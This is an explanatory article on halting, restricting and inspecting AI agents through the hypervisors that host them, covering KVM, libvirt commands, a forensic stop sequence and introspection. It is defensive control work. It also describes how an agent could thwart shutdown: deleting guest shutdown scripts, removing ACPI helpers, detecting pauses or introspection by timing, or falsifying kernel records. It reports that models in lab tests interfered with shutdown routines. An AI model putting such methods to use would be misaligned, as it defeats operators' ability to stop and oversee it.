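# Shutting down and overriding AI agents through the virtual machines that host them

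## Hypervisors, virtual machines and where an AI agent runs

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Several can run on one physical computer. The hypervisor is the software that creates them and controls when each may use the processor, memory and devices. IBM built the first hypervisors in the 1960s to let several operating systems share a single mainframe. One attraction was that if one operating system crashed, the others kept running. The name plays on "supervisor", an older word for the core of an operating system, because a hypervisor supervises several of these. Cloud companies now use hypervisors to rent out virtual machines.

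Many AI agents run inside virtual machines. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting it. An operator can tell an agent to stop, but that works only if the agent complies. The hypervisor can pause, inspect, restrict or end the virtual machine whatever the software inside is doing. But this controls only the virtual machine, and an agent usually has parts outside it.

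### Guests, hosts and containers

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a Linux machine and tells it to find out why a web shop's checkout page keeps failing its tests. The agent can edit files and run programs, and it has administrator rights so that it can install packages. If the Linux machine is a virtual machine, it and everything running in it are called the guest. The host is the physical server and the software that runs it, including the hypervisor.

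The company could use a container instead. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares its kernel with others on the same machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which hands out memory and processor time and controls access to files. Developers like containers because they start quickly and use little memory. But an agent that exploited a flaw in the shared kernel would control the software meant to stop it. In a virtual machine, the coding agent's administrator rights already give it a good deal of control over the guest's kernel, but the hypervisor still runs beneath that kernel. Code in the guest would have to exploit a further flaw to get past the hypervisor, which is called an escape.

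A microVM is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices. An ordinary virtual machine may imitate a graphics card and several kinds of disk controller, but a coding agent needs little more than a disk and a network connection. Leaving out the other devices makes the machine start faster and exposes less of the host's code to the guest. MicroVMs therefore suit services that create a new machine for every task.

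### The three places where an agent runs

When the coding agent runs its first test, the command comes from a model running on servers elsewhere, often in another company's data centre. A program called the harness sends the model a description of the task and a list of available tools, and the model returns text that includes a request to run the test suite. The harness passes that request to the Linux machine, collects the output, adds it to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. The agent is therefore spread over the machine where its tools run, the harness, and the servers that run the model.

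According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, harnesses often run in the same container as the files they work on, so when the container stops, the run stops too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first built its own hosted agent service that way. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the session was lost if the container failed, and that an engineer debugging a stuck session had to open a shell in an environment that often held the customer's data.

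Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now treats the container as one more tool, sending it a name and an input and getting back a string of text. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to the model, and if the model retries, the service can build a new container from a standard recipe. The harness can be replaced too, because the session log is stored outside it and a new harness can read that log and resume from the last event. Anthropic also keeps access credentials out of reach of the container where the model's code runs.

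Some of the reasons for this separation had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic reports that the median wait for a session's first output fell by roughly 60 per cent, because the model no longer had to wait for a container that it might not need. Customers also wanted agents to work on machines inside their own networks. Anthropic is a vendor describing its own product, but its account suggests that commercial pressure favours separating the three places. This creates a problem for the company with the coding agent, because a design that recovers smoothly from a crashed machine will also recover from one that an operator has deliberately killed, unless someone arranges otherwise.

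Sharma and Shah (2026), two independent researchers, reach a similar view from operating systems theory in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*. They point out that a process (a running program, as the operating system tracks it) is only one part of an agent's life. The operator may restart the process or move it to another computer while the agent keeps its identity and task. They argue that ending an agent also means dealing with tool requests still in progress and credentials delegated to it.

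Of the three places, the tool machine is the most likely to run in a virtual machine. It runs code that nobody has reviewed, so operators have the strongest reason to isolate it. Even if they use a container, the rented cloud server beneath it is commonly a virtual machine. Developers may run the harness directly on a laptop or on a cloud server, which is also commonly a virtual machine, though not necessarily the one that holds the tools. Some model servers run in virtual machines that have direct use of the graphics processors (called passthrough), while others run directly on the hardware. In either case, they tend to serve many customers at once, and a company that only buys access to the model does not control the hypervisor, if there is one.

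### Popek and Goldberg's conditions

In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg gave the standard account of what a hypervisor must do. They described a virtual machine as an efficient, isolated duplicate of the real machine and set three conditions for the hypervisor that provides it.

- **Equivalence.** A program has the same effect in the virtual machine as on the real one, apart from differences in timing and in the amount of memory available.
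- **Efficiency.** Most instructions run directly on the processor, without the hypervisor stepping in.
- **Resource control.** A program in the virtual machine cannot reach any resource that the hypervisor has not allotted to it, and the hypervisor can, under certain circumstances, take back what it has allotted.

Equivalence lets the coding agent use ordinary Linux tools unmodified. Resource control makes a hypervisor a possible off switch. Confinement, the first half of that condition, would not be enough alone, because a perfectly confined agent could keep computing forever. The second half lets the hypervisor take resources back, and software that loses its memory and processor time stops whether or not it cooperates.

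Popek and Goldberg also worked out when a processor makes this possible. They modelled the computer's state as S = (E, M, P, R), where E is the contents of memory, M is the processor's mode (supervisor or user), P marks the next instruction, and R = (l, b) records where a program's share of memory begins and how large it is. When a program uses address a, the processor adds l to find the physical location. If a is at least b, the processor traps, meaning it abandons the instruction, saves its place and jumps to the hypervisor. With l = 1,000 and b = 500, the guest's address 20 refers to physical location 1,020, and its address 600 causes a trap.

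Guest code could get around this by rewriting R to claim more memory, so the instruction that loads R must trap as well. The general rule follows from that example. An instruction is *privileged* if it traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode. It is *sensitive* if it changes the memory allotment or the processor's mode, or if its result depends on either the mode or the program's position in physical memory. Popek and Goldberg proved that a hypervisor meeting all three conditions can exist if every sensitive instruction is also privileged:

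sensitive instructions ⊆ privileged instructions

The proof constructs a hypervisor. It controls resources because any instruction that would alter their allotment traps, and it is efficient because harmless instructions run directly. For each instruction that traps, the hypervisor has a routine that reproduces the effect the instruction would have had on a real machine. Since each single instruction then has the correct effect, so do sequences of them.

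A single instruction that is sensitive but not privileged can prevent a computer from hosting a full virtual machine in Popek and Goldberg's sense. The PDP-10, a computer of the period, had one such instruction, used for returning to user mode. Processors in the x86 family, which later ran most of the world's servers, had the same kind of defect until Intel and AMD added hardware support for virtualization in 2005. In the Cooperative Computing Lab's *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a teacher of operating systems at the University of Notre Dame calls Popek and Goldberg's theorem the most important result in computer science to have been persistently ignored.

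However, the theorem doesn't cover everything an off switch needs. To keep the proof simple, Popek and Goldberg left out input and output devices and interrupts, and they did not count the processor as a resource. In their model, a guest that ran harmless instructions in an endless loop would never trap, so the hypervisor would never run again. They acknowledged that practical systems, where several virtual machines take turns, would have to treat the processor as a resource. To take the processor back from a guest that does not release it, a hypervisor needs interrupts and the privilege levels that govern them.

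### Privilege levels

A processor runs every piece of code at some privilege level, which determines what the code can do. RISC-V, an openly published processor design, has three basic levels, for example, according to the *Introduction* to its privileged architecture: user for applications, supervisor for operating systems, and machine for the most trusted code. Optional extensions support a hypervisor. When code attempts something its level forbids, the processor raises an exception, which normally passes control to the layer beneath. If an application runs for too long, a timer interrupt makes the processor switch to a handler that usually runs at a more privileged level.

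Operating systems constantly turn off some interrupts so that they can finish delicate operations undisturbed. On a RISC-V processor, an agent with administrator rights cannot use this ability to keep the hypervisor out. An enable bit turns interrupts for the current privilege level on or off. Interrupts for less privileged levels stay off and those for more privileged levels stay on, however their own enable bits are set. The guest's kernel can therefore turn off its own interrupts but not the hypervisor's. Intel, AMD and Arm processors achieve the same result with different mechanisms.

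A coding agent could install a module in its Linux kernel that disables every interrupt the kernel controls and enters an endless loop. The virtual machine would look frozen from the inside, but the processor would still leave guest code when the hypervisor's timer fired, an event called a VM exit. For this to work, the hypervisor must set the timer and reserve its interrupt for itself before it lets the guest run. The exit only returns control to the hypervisor, which must then take further steps to halt the virtual machine.

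The lower layer also affects what the guest can find out about its computer. RISC-V's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13* requires less privileged code to ask the layer beneath it for a description of the processor's features instead of reading them from the hardware, and a hypervisor can alter that description. The coding agent would also gain nothing by starting its own hypervisor inside the guest. Popek and Goldberg showed that hypervisors can nest, with one running in a virtual machine that another provides, and the outermost one keeps control of all the others' resources.

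### Judging a control point

Everything so far assumes that the hypervisor and the processor work correctly. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for the parts that must work correctly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in the glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Which parts it includes depends on the claim being made. For the claim that the company can stop the Linux machine without the agent's cooperation, it includes the processor, its firmware, the hypervisor and the management software through which staff issue the command. It doesn't include the guest's kernel or the model. Sharma and Shah also exclude models from the trusted computing base of their proposed system, because a model's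 outputs may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. Their system would treat those outputs as proposals that need approval.

The usual tests for a security mechanism come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. Anderson considered computers shared by many people, some without clearance for the secrets stored there. He thought the defences against outsiders largely adequate, but worried about malicious users with legitimate access who could write programs and would use them to seize control of the operating system. An agent with a command line is in much the same position. Anderson's remedy was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, programs or devices against a list of what the user may do. He required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test fully.

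The controls available for the coding agent differ in how well they meet these tests. A shutdown script inside the guest fails the first test, since the agent's administrator rights let it edit or delete the script. A check in the harness does better if the harness runs elsewhere, but the harness only handles requests from the model. A program the agent has already launched on the Linux machine can keep running without going through the harness, so the check is not always invoked. A container relies on the shared kernel, which handles every request for a file or a network connection. It therefore does well on the second test, but it does badly on the third because the kernel is so large. Operating systems in 1972 had more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson already considered it virtually impossible to validate them. The Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of code.

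A guest cannot tamper with its hypervisor unless it escapes the virtual machine, so the hypervisor can reasonably be called tamper-proof. Whether it is always invoked depends on what it is used for. It gets control whenever the guest tries to exceed its allotment and whenever the timer fires, which is enough to stop the machine. It does not examine each instruction, because the efficiency condition requires most instructions to run without it. The hypervisor can therefore stop anything the coding agent is doing on the Linux machine, but it has very little information about what that activity means.

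Anderson suggested virtual machines, like those of IBM's CP-67 system, as another route to secure computing. He thought they gave adequate control over running programs, but his main reservation was that they might restrict data sharing too much. Hypervisors differ widely in size. Xen and VMware ESXi run directly on the hardware, while VirtualBox runs as a program on an ordinary operating system. KVM turns the Linux kernel itself into a hypervisor, so a company that runs its coding agent under KVM has to count the host's Linux kernel as part of its trusted computing base.

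## How a hypervisor halts a virtual machine

Under KVM, a virtual machine is an ordinary process on a Linux host. The guest's code runs only while that process keeps calling the host's kernel to execute it. To halt the guest, the host interrupts the processor cores that are running guest code and does not let them resume it.

Suppose the company runs its coding agent's Linux machine this way, gives it four virtual processors and names it `agent-vm`. KVM handles the processor and memory, and a second program simulates the disk and network card. The second program is often QEMU, an open-source emulator, or Firecracker, a smaller program that Amazon wrote for microVMs.

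### From the command to the processor core

To pause a virtual machine named `agent-vm`, an operator can run `virsh suspend agent-vm`. The `virsh` tool is part of libvirt, which is widely used to manage virtual machines. libvirt finds the QEMU process behind `agent-vm` and sends it the command `stop` through the QEMU Machine Protocol, which lets other programs operate QEMU. According to QEMU's *qmp commands*, this command stops the emulator. With Firecracker, the operator sends a request to a local socket to set the machine's state to "Paused", as Firecracker's *snapshot support* explains.

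The next step depends on how QEMU runs the guest. According to *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, a program asks KVM to create a virtual machine, adds virtual processors to it, and receives a handle for each one. QEMU gives every virtual processor its own thread, a part of the process that Linux can schedule separately. The thread calls `KVM_RUN`, which switches the thread's core to guest code. The call returns when the guest does something QEMU must handle, such as writing to the simulated disk. QEMU handles it and calls `KVM_RUN` again. A running virtual machine is therefore a set of loops in a host process, one for each virtual processor.

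`KVM_RUN` also returns when the thread receives a signal, a brief notification that Linux delivers to a process or thread. On receiving `stop`, QEMU records that the machine should halt and signals all four threads. A signal might reach a thread between two `KVM_RUN` calls, when it is running no guest code, so the thread's signal handler can set a field named `immediate_exit`. KVM reads this field at the start of the next `KVM_RUN` and, if it is set, returns at once without running the guest.

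A core running guest code does not check for host signals, so Linux sends it an interprocessor interrupt, a hardware interrupt from one core to another. The interrupt causes a VM exit, in which the processor saves essential parts of the guest's state, including the address of the next instruction, in memory that the hypervisor controls. It then loads the host's state. KVM saves the remaining registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values a program is using.

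QEMU can then read this state. On an x86 processor, one call returns the sixteen general-purpose registers, the address of the next instruction and a register of status flags. Other calls return the floating-point values and the control registers, one of which holds the location of the guest's memory maps. With these values, the guest's memory and the state of its simulated devices, the machine can later continue from the same instruction.

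Back in the host's kernel, KVM finds the pending signal and returns from `KVM_RUN` with an error code instead of re-entering the guest. The QEMU thread detects that the machine should halt and waits. When all four threads are waiting, the guest has stopped. Nothing inside it can restart it, because only the host process can call `KVM_RUN`.

### A virtual processor with its interrupts disabled

The four virtual processors will probably be doing different things when the operator's command arrives. Suppose the first is running the test suite and the second is idle. The third has just issued a disk write, so its thread is busy in QEMU. The fourth is running the kernel module described earlier, which disables the guest's interrupts and loops forever.

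KVM's developers use the term "kick" for one thread bringing a virtual processor out of guest code. The Linux kernel documentation's *KVM VCPU Requests* lists three possible actions, depending on what the virtual processor is doing. If it is running guest code, the kick sends an interrupt to the physical core and forces an exit. If it is sleeping, the kick wakes its thread. If it is already awake and outside guest code, there is nothing to do except make sure that it does not go back in. QEMU's signals have to deal with the same three situations.

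The fourth virtual processor is the hard case because it is looping with its interrupts disabled. As on RISC-V, the guest's kernel can turn off only its own interrupts. On an x86 processor it does so by clearing a flag in the status register, but KVM has already configured the processor to leave guest code on any physical interrupt, regardless of that flag. The core interrupts the loop between two instructions, saves the guest's state and jumps to KVM. The saved state includes the cleared flag, so if the operator later resumes the machine, the fourth virtual processor will continue looping with its interrupts still disabled.

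A request could also be missed if it arrives after a virtual processor's last check for requests but before an interrupt could force an exit from the guest. KVM prevents this by fixing the order of operations in both threads. The thread entering the guest turns off interrupts on its physical core, marks itself as being in guest mode, and only then checks for requests. The thread making the request records it first and then reads the mark. If the entering thread checked too early to see the request, its mark was already in place when the requesting thread read it, so the requesting thread sends an interrupt. The physical core holds that interrupt until it enters the guest, when interrupts come back on, and then exits again. Both threads use memory barriers, instructions that keep the processor from reordering these reads and writes.

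The host cannot always take back the core. Processors accept interrupts only at certain points in execution, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, a malicious guest on an x86 processor can keep such points from occurring. The core then stays stuck in guest code, and neither the host nor any other virtual machine can use it. Some processors have a safeguard called a notify VM exit, which forces an exit if no such point occurs within a set time. KVM leaves this safeguard off by default, and the operator's software has to turn it on when it creates the virtual machine. If the safeguard is off, killing the QEMU process may not help, because Linux cannot finish ending a thread while its core is trapped in guest code. The remaining options are to restart the host or cut its power through the hardware controls beneath the hypervisor.

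### Four kinds of stop

Pausing is one way to halt a guest. A graceful shutdown sends the guest a request to shut itself down. A forced stop ends the virtual machine from outside. A reset restarts the virtual machine, like the reset button on a physical computer.

| | Graceful shutdown | Pause | Forced stop | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvirt command | `virsh shutdown` | `virsh suspend` | `virsh destroy` | `virsh reset` |
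| Needs the guest's cooperation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keeps running programs in memory | No | Yes | No | No |
| State of the disk | Clean, if the guest finishes | Frozen, with recent changes possibly still in memory | As after a power cut | As after a power cut |
| Reversible | No, but the machine can boot again | Yes, with `virsh resume` | No, but the machine can usually boot again | No, and the machine boots again at once |

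A paused virtual machine keeps its memory but gets no processor time. *Shutting off, Shutting down, Rebooting, and Forcing a Shutdown*, from an older Red Hat guide to its Linux distribution, adds that disk and network traffic also stop. This applies to simulated devices, but a physical device that the guest uses directly may stay active. The guest may be able to tell that it was paused. The host can set a flag, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *KVM-specific MSRs*, that shows the guest that the host paused one of its virtual processors. Code in the guest might also notice after resuming that an outside clock has jumped ahead.

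Despite its name, the `virsh destroy` command leaves a virtual machine's disk intact. Arch Linux's *virsh(1)* manual page compares the command to pulling the power cord out of a physical machine. If libvirt has a permanent definition of the machine, the operator can start it again later. On a KVM host, the command ends the QEMU process. If the process does not exit after a termination request, libvirt can send `SIGKILL`, a signal that no Linux process can block or handle. The kernel then closes the process's files, including its handles to the virtual machine.

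KVM frees the guest's memory only when the last copy of the machine's main handle closes. If QEMU had passed a copy to another process, the memory could remain allocated after QEMU was gone, which is why kernel developers discourage such copies. The guest would not keep running, because KVM supports controlling a virtual machine only from the process that created it, but the leftover memory could still contain passwords or other data that the operator believed was gone.

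A reset clears a hung machine, but it is a poor way to stop an agent because the guest immediately boots from the same disk and launches any program that the agent set to run at startup.

How an operator can stop a virtual machine also depends on how they started it. Firecracker can run with its control interface turned off, which simplifies setup. According to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Hands-On Firecracker*, the operator can then control the running machine only by sending a termination signal to its host process. This ends the machine, but the operator can't use Firecracker's pause command and so can't save a snapshot first.

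Red Hat describes a pause as immediate but does not say how long it takes. For a forced stop, the Arch Linux manual mentions only a "reasonable timeout" before libvirt resorts to extreme measures. A graceful shutdown has no inherent time limit, because the guest's software determines when it is complete.

### Why a graceful shutdown cannot be the last resort

A graceful shutdown is the right choice for a healthy machine because it lets programs save their work, databases close their files, and the kernel write pending data to disk. However, the guest itself must carry out all of these steps.

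The command `virsh shutdown` can deliver its request in several ways. One simulates a press of the power button, using a standard called ACPI. Another sends a message to a helper program running in the guest. Both methods rely on software in the guest to receive the request and act on it. An agent with administrator rights can change how Linux responds to the power button and remove the helper program. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with shutdown routines inside their own environment.

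An ordinary fault can have the same result. The coding agent's test suite might leave behind a program that doesn't exit, so Linux keeps waiting for it. The kernel module with the endless loop might hold a lock that the shutdown routine needs. The operator can't easily tell from outside whether the guest is slow, broken or uncooperative, but the next step should be much the same in each case.

libvirt's status display does not settle the matter. According to Arch Linux, the state "in shutdown" means that the guest's operating system has received notice and should be stopping its operations. This describes what ought to be happening. The reboot command is similar, as it returns once it has issued the request, possibly long before the machine actually restarts. Only the state "shut off" shows that the machine is no longer running.

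The forced stop, `virsh destroy`, has a `--graceful` option that is easy to confuse with a graceful shutdown. The guest's operating system still gets no chance to react, but if the machine fails to stop within the timeout, libvirt returns an error instead of using `SIGKILL`. An emergency script that included the option could therefore leave the machine running.

For routine maintenance, the company can request a graceful shutdown, wait for a fixed period, and then force the stop. The timer must run on the host or on another machine outside the guest. If staff suspect that the agent is working against them, they have good reason to skip the request, because it would warn any program running in the guest and give it time to delete files or send data elsewhere.

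### A safe order for stopping a suspect machine

When the company wants to know what its agent was doing, forcing an immediate stop would destroy much of the evidence. A safer order is:

1. Cut the network.
2. Pause the machine.
3. Copy its memory and disk.
4. Confirm that the pause has held and that the copies are usable.
5. End the machine.

The operator cuts the network first because the most serious harm is likely to be outside the machine, where no later step can undo it. The command `virsh domif-setlink` can set a virtual network card's link to "down", which is like unplugging its cable. The agent can't reverse this from inside the machine, even with administrator rights. If the harness reaches the machine through this network, the model also loses the ability to run new commands there. The operator must repeat the step for every network card and leave out the option `--config`, which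 would change only the machine's stored definition and leave the running guest connected.

A pause also halts network traffic, but disconnecting the network first limits the damage if the pause fails and ensures that the machine is still disconnected if somebody resumes it by mistake. However, code in the guest can detect that the link has gone down and may react before the pause. A script that issues both commands together keeps this interval short. Alternatively, the company can block the traffic in the host's firewall, which looks more like an ordinary network fault from inside the guest.

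The pause keeps the guest from changing anything further, including the evidence. It also has to come before the copy. If the machine has 64 GB of memory and the host can save 2 GB per second, the copy takes 32 seconds. If the guest kept running, the last part of the copy would show a state half a minute later than the first, and a list in one part of memory might refer to data that had moved or disappeared. Firecracker requires a pause before creating a snapshot. The `virsh dump` command in libvirt also pauses the machine before copying, unless it is run with `--live`.

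An investigator needs the memory because much of what the agent did may never have reached the disk. Memory can contain running programs, commands, decryption keys and unsaved files. The operator also needs to copy the disk separately during the same pause. Administrators backing up a healthy machine often run `virsh domfsfreeze` first, which puts the guest's file systems in a consistent state. That command relies on software in the guest, so it is unsuitable here. The operator can do without it because the memory copy will include recent changes missing from the disk.

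The choice of copying command affects what the company can do later. `virsh dump` writes a file for analysis and can leave the machine paused. `virsh save` writes a file from which the machine can resume, but it ends the running machine before the operator can check the file. The saved file doesn't include the disk. If the disk changes before the memory is restored, the two will not match, and the guest may corrupt its own file system. Network connections may also have expired. According to Firecracker's documentation, connections may not survive when another process resumes a guest from a snapshot.

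The operator then confirms the results before doing anything irreversible. `virsh domstate --reason` shows whether the machine is paused and why, which matters because libvirt can also report a pause after a disk error. `virsh domstats --vcpu` shows how much processor time each virtual processor has used, and two readings a few seconds apart should be identical. `virsh domif-getlink` shows whether the network card is still disconnected. These readings come from the host, so the agent cannot falsify them unless it has escaped the guest. The operator should also check that the copies are complete and readable, since the next step erases the original memory.

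Finally, `virsh destroy` ends the machine. The company could leave it paused instead, but it would keep occupying memory, and anyone with access to the management tools could resume it. The operator should also turn off any setting that restarts the machine automatically, such as libvirt's option to start it whenever the host boots. Other systems may be set to replace a lost machine, and those need to be handled separately.

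The company should rehearse this sequence on a disposable machine. Red Hat warns, for example, that suspending a transient virtual machine, one for which libvirt keeps no permanent definition, will delete it. On such a system, the second step would destroy the memory that the third step is meant to save. If the agent is causing serious harm that the first two steps do not stop, the operator should force the stop at once and accept the loss of evidence.

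### What an abrupt stop can damage

When a program saves a file, Linux usually reports success as soon as it has stored the new contents in memory, and writes them to the disk later. If the coding agent's test suite saves its results and the operator forces a stop two seconds later, the results may be lost. Most modern file systems keep a journal of pending changes, which lets them repair their structure at the next boot but does not necessarily preserve the contents of recent files. A well-designed database can protect recent data better because it waits for its log to reach the disk before it confirms a transaction.

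A forced stop can lose slightly less data than a power cut to the whole host. The guest loses its memory in both cases, but after a forced stop the host's kernel is still running and can write out data the guest had already handed to it. If the host loses power, that data may be lost too.

A forced stop can also cause damage on other machines. Suppose the agent is halfway through changing the structure of the web shop's customer database, which runs on a separate server. The stop ends the agent's program but does not reverse the changes it has already made. The database might be left with some tables in the new form and others in the old, or with a lock that blocks customers until the server detects the lost connection. If the agent makes such changes as a single transaction, the database can cancel them automatically.

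A pause can cause trouble too, even though it is reversible. Some services run as a group of machines, with one acting as leader. If an operator pauses the leader, the others may treat it as failed and choose a new one. When the operator resumes the first machine, it may briefly keep acting as leader, and the two machines could issue conflicting instructions. Well-designed groups give each leader a number and reject instructions that carry an old number.

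Halting a virtual machine takes the most preparation when the agent controls physical equipment. If the agent's last command turned on a laboratory heater, the heater may stay on after the virtual machine stops. A separate controller can prevent this by switching the heater off when no valid message arrives for, say, one second. The right fallback depends on the equipment, since a conveyor belt should usually stop but a cooling pump may need to keep running. A pause interrupts the messages just as a forced stop does, so the separate controller has to be in place before an operator uses either.

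## Inspecting, restricting and rolling back a running virtual machine

A hypervisor can also restrict a virtual machine without stopping it. This is useful when staff suspect a problem but have no proof, or when a sudden stop would damage other systems. The operator of `agent-vm` can slow its processors, refuse its network and disk requests, lock parts of its memory, or read that memory to find out what is running. The operator can also return the machine to an earlier state, but this does not undo anything the agent did outside the machine.

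### Restricting a machine without stopping it

The host throttles a virtual machine by running its virtual processors for only part of each interval. Under KVM, each virtual processor runs as a thread, which Linux can limit like any other thread. libvirt expresses the limit as a period and a quota, both in microseconds. With a period of 100,000 and a quota of 10,000, each of the four virtual processors in `agent-vm` can run for at most 10 milliseconds in every 100. A test suite that normally keeps the processors busy for five minutes would take about fifty minutes.

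Code in the guest can easily detect throttling. KVM can report "steal time", the time a virtual processor was ready to run but the host did not run it, and ordinary Linux tools display it. If the operator turns this report off, a program could still detect the slowdown by timing a fixed calculation against an outside clock. It could not determine the cause, because a host busy with other customers' machines produces the same symptoms.

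Throttling the processor works well against activity that needs a lot of computation, such as guessing passwords, but does little against an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model's reply. A command that deletes a customer database on another server may need only a few milliseconds of processor time in the guest.

Blocking requests is usually a better way to prevent harm outside the machine. A simulated network card or disk does nothing until software on the host handles the guest's requests, so the host can refuse, delay or filter each one. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents that works this way. The agent runs in a virtual machine under QEMU and KVM, and the host's firewall does all the filtering. The agent can read the host's copy of the code but can't write to it, so it works on its own copy and a person fetches the changes.

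*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a stricter design, a microVM with no network card. Anything leaving the microVM must pass through a program on the host, called a door, which allows or blocks it and records the decision.

Inside the guest, a blocked network connection fails or times out. A blocked disk is more disruptive. If the host holds the requests, programs that need the disk freeze, and if it returns errors, many Linux systems make the whole file system read-only. The host cannot filter requests this way when the guest uses a physical device through passthrough, because most of them go straight to the device.

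The hypervisor can also make parts of the guest's memory read-only. Modern processors translate every memory address the guest uses through tables that only the hypervisor can change, and the hypervisor can mark a page of memory, usually 4,096 bytes, as read-only in these tables. Reads continue at full speed, but a write causes a VM exit, and the hypervisor can then allow the write, discard it or pause the machine. The guest's own tables still list the page as writable, so code in the guest has no direct sign of the restriction until it tries to write.

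An operator could protect the guest's kernel code this way, even from an agent with administrator rights. However, Linux rewrites small parts of its own code while running, for example when someone turns on a tracing tool. The hypervisor needs rules to tell these changes from tampering, or it will halt healthy machines.

Single-stepping gives the closest control. The hypervisor makes the processor leave guest code after every instruction, so an investigator can examine the registers before continuing. If each exit and return took two microseconds, a virtual processor could run at most 500,000 instructions per second instead of the usual billions. Any program that checked a clock could detect the delay, and network connections would time out. Single-stepping is therefore practical only for short stretches of code, preferably on a copy of the machine.

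### Introspection and the Livewire prototype

The operator needs to know what is happening in the guest to decide which of these restrictions to use. One way to find out is introspection, which means reading the guest's memory and processor state from outside. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) introduced the term and presented a prototype called Livewire.

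Intrusion detectors are programs that look for signs of a break-in. A detector installed on the computer it protects can see files and processes well, but an intruder who takes over the computer can disable it or feed it false information. A detector on the network is harder to attack, but it has to infer what is happening from traffic alone. To address both problems, Garfinkel and Rosenblum moved the detector outside the virtual machine it monitors while keeping much of its view of what happens inside.

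Their design relies on three properties of a hypervisor. Software in the guest cannot alter the detector (isolation), the detector can read all of the guest's memory, registers and device state (inspection), and the hypervisor can step in when the guest attempts certain operations (interposition). They added hooks to VMware Workstation, a commercial hypervisor. A separate library translated raw memory into information about the state of the guest's Linux system, which a policy engine used to detect problems. The engine could suspend, resume, copy or reboot the virtual machine.

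Livewire had six detection policies. Four of them checked the guest at intervals:

- A "lie detector" compared what the guest's own tools reported, such as a list of processes, with what the guest's memory showed. A mismatch suggested that an intruder was hiding something.
- An integrity check compared the code of running programs with known good copies.
- A signature scan searched all of memory for text found in known attack tools.
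- Another check looked for programs using raw sockets, a low-level form of network access that some hidden backdoors need.

The other two policies responded to events as they happened. The first made the kernel's code and other sensitive memory read-only and halted the machine if anything tried to change them. The second kept the network card from capturing traffic meant for other computers.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum tested Livewire against publicly available attack tools. The memory policy blocked every kernel backdoor they tried, and the network policy stopped the packet sniffers. The signature scan sometimes found malicious code while the guest was still downloading it. The scan also raised false alarms at first, because one signature that worked well for searching files was a word too common to use for searching all of memory.

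The two event-driven policies caused no measurable slowdown in a test that unpacked the Linux source code. The periodic checks slowed the guest, and the slowdown became erratic as they ran more often. Running them less often reduces the slowdown, but they may then miss a program that starts and finishes between two checks. These results show that the design worked against standard tools of the time, but not how it would perform against an opponent who knew about Livewire and planned around it.

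When an event-driven policy triggered, Livewire also kept the guest suspended until the detector signaled the hypervisor to resume it. This was useful if the detector crashed, because the guest stayed suspended instead of running unmonitored.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a guest can detect introspection. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) describes outside observation as difficult to detect from within. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought it almost impossible to hide a hypervisor, because some operations take longer in a virtual machine, and warned that timing could also reveal the activity of a detector monitoring the guest. Today an agent learns very little from finding a hypervisor, since so many cloud servers are virtual machines. Unusual delays around particular operations would be stronger evidence of introspection.

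Commercial hypervisors later supported the method. According to Xen Project's *Virtual Machine Introspection*, VMware introduced an interface for it in 2008 but deprecated the interface in 2012 because of significant limitations at scale. Xen added its own interfaces in 2009, building on work at Georgia Tech.

### The semantic gap

A monitor on the host is not enough to show what a guest is doing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a detector for unauthorised agents on company computers, excludes agents inside virtual machines because their processes and network connections are invisible from the host. A hypervisor can read the guest's memory, but only as raw bytes. The difference between those bytes and objects such as processes and files is called the semantic gap.

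Suppose an operator wants a list of the processes in `agent-vm`. Software on the host looks up the address of the kernel's first process record in debugging information for the exact version of Linux in the guest. It converts this address to a physical location using the guest's memory maps. According to the debugging information, the process's number might be 2,000 bytes into the record and its name 700 bytes after that. The software reads both, follows a link to the next record, and repeats this until it returns to the first.

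If an update to Linux adds a field to the record, the later fields move and the same software reads the wrong bytes. Livewire dealt with this by adapting a tool for analysing crashed Linux kernels that already handled differences between versions. Later researchers tried to automate more of the work. According to *RealmEye* (2026), Virtuoso used automated training to find ways to extract information, while VMST redirected a program's reads of kernel data to the machine under observation. LibVMI is now the standard open-source framework. All of these need a hypervisor that can read the guest's memory, which encrypted virtual machines prevent.

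Files are harder to reconstruct than processes, because part of a file may be in memory while the rest is on disk. *A High-performance Real-time Container File Monitoring Approach Based on Virtual Machine Introspection* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs the files of containers running inside a virtual machine under Xen. It identifies operations that affect protected files and blocks malicious access immediately. However, the guest has to help set up an area of memory for those files before the container starts, so the operator must prepare the machine while it is still trustworthy.

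An agent that controls its kernel could also rearrange the kernel's records so that software on the host reads an outdated or false version of them. Malformed records could crash the monitor or exploit a flaw in it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore treated everything from the guest as potentially hostile, and ran the software that interpreted it as a separate process with few privileges. Introspection gives the operator better evidence than the guest's own reports, but it adds code to the host that must handle hostile data safely.

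### Why intentions are harder to read

Even perfect introspection may not show whether the coding agent is making a requested backup or stealing data. In both cases, the agent could copy the web shop's customer database to a file and send it to an outside server, with identical processes, files and connections. *AgenticOS* (2026) makes the same point about system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel. Calls that open files or connect to a network are neutral on their own, but a program can combine them to do almost anything.

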